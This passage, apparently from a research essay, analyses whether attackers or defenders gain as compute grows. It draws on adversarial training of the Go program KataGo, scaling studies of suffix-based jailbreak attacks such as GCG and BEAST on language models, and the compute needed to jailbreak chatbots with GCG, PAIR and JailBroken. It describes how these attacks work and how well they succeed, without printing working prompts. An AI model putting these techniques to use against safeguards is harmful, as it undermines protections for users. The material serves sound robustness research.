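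Some conflicts never reach the stage at which defenders gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. If $A$ missiles face $D$ interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with probability $P$, and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability $Q$, the expected number of hits is

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}.$$

If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, 4% of missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000. More spending on both sides helps the attacker unless the ship can fire enough interceptors to block every path.

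### Whether adversarial inputs can run out

In the software model, defenders eventually gain the advantage because a program has a limited number of flaws and a patch makes a flaw useless to attackers. Adversarial inputs, which Garfinkel and Dafoe did not discuss, fit both assumptions less well.

Developers can't train on every possible input, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. They have to hope that training on one attack also protects against many others, so the number of distinct weaknesses, which nobody knows, matters more than the number of inputs. Unlike a software patch, training on an attack usually lowers its chance of working without stopping it completely.

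*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a defender with fixed capacity $c$ and an attacker who can choose among $S$ combinations of skills. The defender's coverage of each combination is $c/S$, so the attacker does better as $S$ grows. To keep the same coverage against ten times as many combinations, the defender would need ten times the capacity, or less if protection against one combination carried over to others.

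### Adversarially trained Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether a defender can fix every weakness. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse to be robust. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. It used a "cyclic" attack, which exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

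In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new version of KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, but the researchers could still train new adversaries that beat it.

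They also attacked versions of KataGo that its developer had trained on examples of the cyclic attack. The table shows some of the results. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
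| Training on cyclic positions | A different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final adversary in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained adversary | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The same separately trained adversary | Under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

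Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the cyclic one. People see little difference between the variants and can easily defend against all of them, but KataGo's protection against one carried over poorly to the next. A new program that replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, still lost 78% of its games to an adapted cyclic attack, even with 65,536 visits per move.

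Nine rounds of defence did not clearly increase the compute needed to train a new attack on the Go program KataGo when it searched little. With the defended KataGo at 256 visits per move, a separately trained adversary won more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary took longer to learn to beat the undefended program.

The experiment also supports the case for reducing the compute needed to find attacks. Training KataGo to resist a fixed attack took little compute, but finding each new attack took a lot. Across the nine rounds, the attack side used 18 times as much compute as the defence side. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and suggest looking for search methods efficient enough to build one.

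### Measuring the slope for language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, the research non-profit that also ran the Go experiments, measured more directly how attack cost rises when defenders spend more. The results here are from the paper's February 2025 version. The researchers used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and newer Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion weights.

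They used seven tasks:

- **Spam** and **IMDB** ask whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive.
- **Helpful** and **Harmless** ask which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful or more harmless.
- **PasswordMatch** and **WordLength** ask whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer.
- **StrongREJECT** tests whether a chatbot answers harmful requests.

Only StrongREJECT requires the model to write an answer. The other tasks are classification tasks, which even very small models can do, and it is easy to tell whether an attack on them has worked. For these, the attack success rate is the share of examples the model classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

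All three attacks add tokens to the end of the input. GCG optimises a separate set of ten tokens for each example. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step. RandomToken tries random sets of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On IMDB, the GCG attack's success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On Spam, the success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion weights than for one with 124 million, and model size made no difference on WordLength.

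More attack compute helped much more consistently. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=B\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $B$ and $a$ depend on the model, task and attack. With $a=1$, doubling the compute roughly doubles a low success rate. When the success rate is already close to 100%, doubling the compute roughly halves the share of attacks that fail.

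The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They made the attacks stronger as training went on, because a fixed attack soon stopped working. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

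Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute GCG needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On Spam, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute GCG needed. This held for every model they plotted, up to 6.7 billion weights. If the attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attack success rate would therefore rise.

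The paper plots the slopes but does not give their values. If the slope were 0.6, to take one value below 1, doubling the defender's training compute would multiply the attack cost by about 1.5. Multiplying the attack cost by ten would take about 46 times the training compute.

### Paying once or for every attack

A slope compares how fast the defender's and attacker's compute grow, but the two sides use that compute differently. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment runs a new search for every example. A Pythia model with about a billion weights had eight rounds of training with 200 attacks each, and each attack ran for 8 to 64 GCG iterations, for a total of roughly 58,000. The strongest test attack used 128 iterations per example, so an attacker could target about 450 emails with the same amount of search.

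A 2% success rate also means the attacker has to try about 50 emails for each one that gets through. An attack can therefore cost more than it is worth, even with a slope below 1. However, the attacker would spend much less if one suffix worked on many inputs, as Zou and colleagues' suffixes often did. Howe and colleagues optimised a new suffix for each input, so their results don't measure this saving.

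### What changes as models grow

Larger models improved the defender's position even though the slope stayed below 1. Howe and colleagues measured attack and defense compute as fractions of the model's pretraining compute, because larger models take more compute for both sides to run. When defenders used the same fraction for adversarial training, attackers needed a larger fraction to attack larger models. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

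*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the published data to find how much adversarial training a model needs to cut GCG's success rate to 10%. On Spam, the required compute grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model in this analysis was about 340 times as large as the smallest but needed about 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

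This exponent compares models of different sizes under an attack of fixed strength, not different amounts of training for one model. It is therefore not the scaling slope, although it happens to match the 0.6 in the example above.

The trend with model size may be weaker than it looks, because the training procedure also changed. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which may have made the small models seem to need more compute to defend. Canale also fitted the trend to only the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds. The exponent was 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm the trend.

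The slope measurements stop at 6.7 billion weights, so extending the trend to today's leading models would be a large step. Howe and colleagues point out that more capable models are also more attractive targets. They also review research on image classifiers, where larger networks and more training data improve robustness, but some studies conclude that scale alone isn't enough.

### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

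The slopes apply when the attacker uses the same method as the defender. Howe and colleagues also tested the GCG-trained models against other attacks. At every model size, the protection carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack than GCG. It was less reliable when they moved the attack to a different part of the input.

During training, attacks always came at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted GCG's tokens 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This last test used only one training run per model because it took so much compute, but it suggests that what the models learned was partly specific to attacks at the end. The slopes were even less favourable to defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training.

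Training on RandomToken, a weaker attack, was less useful. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. In Canale's analysis of the same experiments, GCG's success rate never fell to 10% against any model trained on RandomToken. Single-step attacks worked much better as training data for image classifiers, but defenders can't assume that a search that uses less compute will be good enough for text.

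### Attack costs for chatbots

Howe and colleagues found that larger safety-trained Qwen2.5 models were harder to attack, but they did not adversarially train any chatbots. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to jailbreak chatbots of different sizes and at different stages of training. Their results show whether attack costs rise together, but don't give a scaling slope because they didn't measure the defenders' compute.

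The attacks were GCG, PAIR and JailBroken. JailBroken disguises a request with templates such as a role-play or an encoded message. The table shows the average compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half of the HarmBench requests had succeeded. "Not reached" means fewer than half succeeded within ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
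| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before post-training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised training | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

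GCG took about 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the larger model being 14 times the size, because GCG has to test every candidate on it. JailBroken took only 2.8 times as much compute. An attacker can choose the method that takes the least compute, which was JailBroken for every model in the table, so a large increase in the compute GCG needs may give little protection.

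More training also didn't always make attacks more expensive. Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers. The two later stages, which had other goals besides safety, made JailBroken about half as expensive. Qwen3's extra safety training, which did target harmful answers, made PAIR and JailBroken somewhat more expensive, but it raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

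These results come from weak attacks. GCG ran for only ten steps instead of the usual 500, and none of the attacks was tailored to a particular defence. A determined attacker might find a method that takes less compute, so the compute figures are best used to compare models.

### Spending more each time the model runs

Defenders can also spend more compute when the model is in use. A Go program can search more positions before it moves, and a language model can reason for longer before it answers.

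In Go, extra search protected KataGo much better after adversarial training than before it. The cyclic attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* could beat the undefended KataGo even when KataGo used up to 10 million visits per move. After the nine rounds of training, an eightfold increase in search almost completely stopped the separately trained adversary, but the final adversary in the series still won often even when KataGo used far more search than that.

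Extra search by KataGo also increased the compute needed to train an attack. Tseng and colleagues found that when KataGo used 1,024 visits instead of 256, training the adversary took slightly more than four times as much compute. That slope, about 1 or slightly more, is higher than those Howe and colleagues found for adversarial training. Much of the increase came from running KataGo itself, because the adversary learns by playing against it.

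A defender who relies on extra search must run it on every move, even against honest opponents, while an attacker can train an adversary once and use it in many games. For a popular chatbot, quadrupling the compute used for every answer could cost far more than another round of adversarial training. A developer could limit the expense by having the chatbot reason for longer only on risky requests, but would then need a way to recognise them.

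Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, which suggests that longer reasoning can reliably make language models more robust.

### When cheaper search helps the defender

Both sides have costs other than search, so the slope alone doesn't determine who gains from cheaper search. The following model is an illustration rather than a published result. Suppose search becomes $c$ times cheaper, and that it previously made up a share $f$ of the defender's costs and a share $g$ of the attacker's. With the same budgets as before, the defender can afford $m_D$ times as much adversarial training and the attacker $m_A$ times as much attacking, where

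$$m_D=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/c},\qquad m_A=\frac{1}{(1-g)+g/c}.$$

With a scaling slope of $s$, the extra training makes the attack $m_D^{\,s}$ times as demanding. The defender therefore gains if

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/c}\right)^{s}>\frac{1}{(1-g)+g/c}.$$

If search becomes ten times cheaper ($c=10$), a defender who spends 90% of the budget on it ($f=0.9$) can afford 5.3 times as much training. With an assumed slope of 0.6, that makes attacks 2.7 times as demanding. An attacker who pays only for search ($g=1$) can do ten times as much of it, so the attacker gains. If search is a fifth of the attacker's costs ($g=0.2$), the attacker can afford 1.2 times as many attacks, so the defender gains. The two sides break even when search is about 70% of the attacker's costs.

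An attacker who pays only for search always gains if the slope is below 1, however much the defender spends on search. In that case $m_A=c$. The defender's $m_D$ can't exceed $c$ even if all their spending goes on search, so

$$m_D^{\,s}\le c^{\,s}<c=m_A\qquad\text{for } c>1 \text{ and } 0<s<1.$$

The table shows the break-even value of $g$ for a tenfold price cut. The defender gains if search makes up less than this share of the attacker's costs.

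| Search as a share of the defender's costs | $s=0.3$ | $s=0.6$ | $s=1$ | $s=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 44% | 70% | 90% | Defender always gains |
| 99% | 54% | 82% | 99% | Defender always gains |

The defender's share ranges from about half with CAT to over 99% with R2D2. The attacker's share varies even more, from nearly 100% for someone running a free tool on their own computer to a few percent for a criminal who spends mostly on labour and accounts.

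Even free search wouldn't help every defender. With $f=0.9$ and $s=0.6$, the break-even point rises only from 70% to 75% when the price of search falls from a tenth of its old level to zero. The defender still has to pay for the rest of training, which limits how much more training they can do.

The model assumes that both sides use the same search and get the same price cut. If a method makes only the defender's search cheaper, as free adversarial training does, $m_A$ stays at 1 and the defender gains whenever $s$ is above zero. If the price falls after release and the developer doesn't retrain, the attacker gains instead. The model also assumes that extra training leaves utility unchanged and that $s$ stays constant. If the attacker switches to a method the training doesn't protect against, $s$ is effectively zero, and any price cut that reaches the attacker helps them.

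The model also assumes that the attacker's other costs grow with the number of attacks. That is reasonable for accounts that a provider bans after a few failed attempts, but wrong for a tool that the attacker builds once, because the attacker can put all the savings into more search. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the attacker gets ten times as much of it for the same total budget, even if search was only a small part of that budget.
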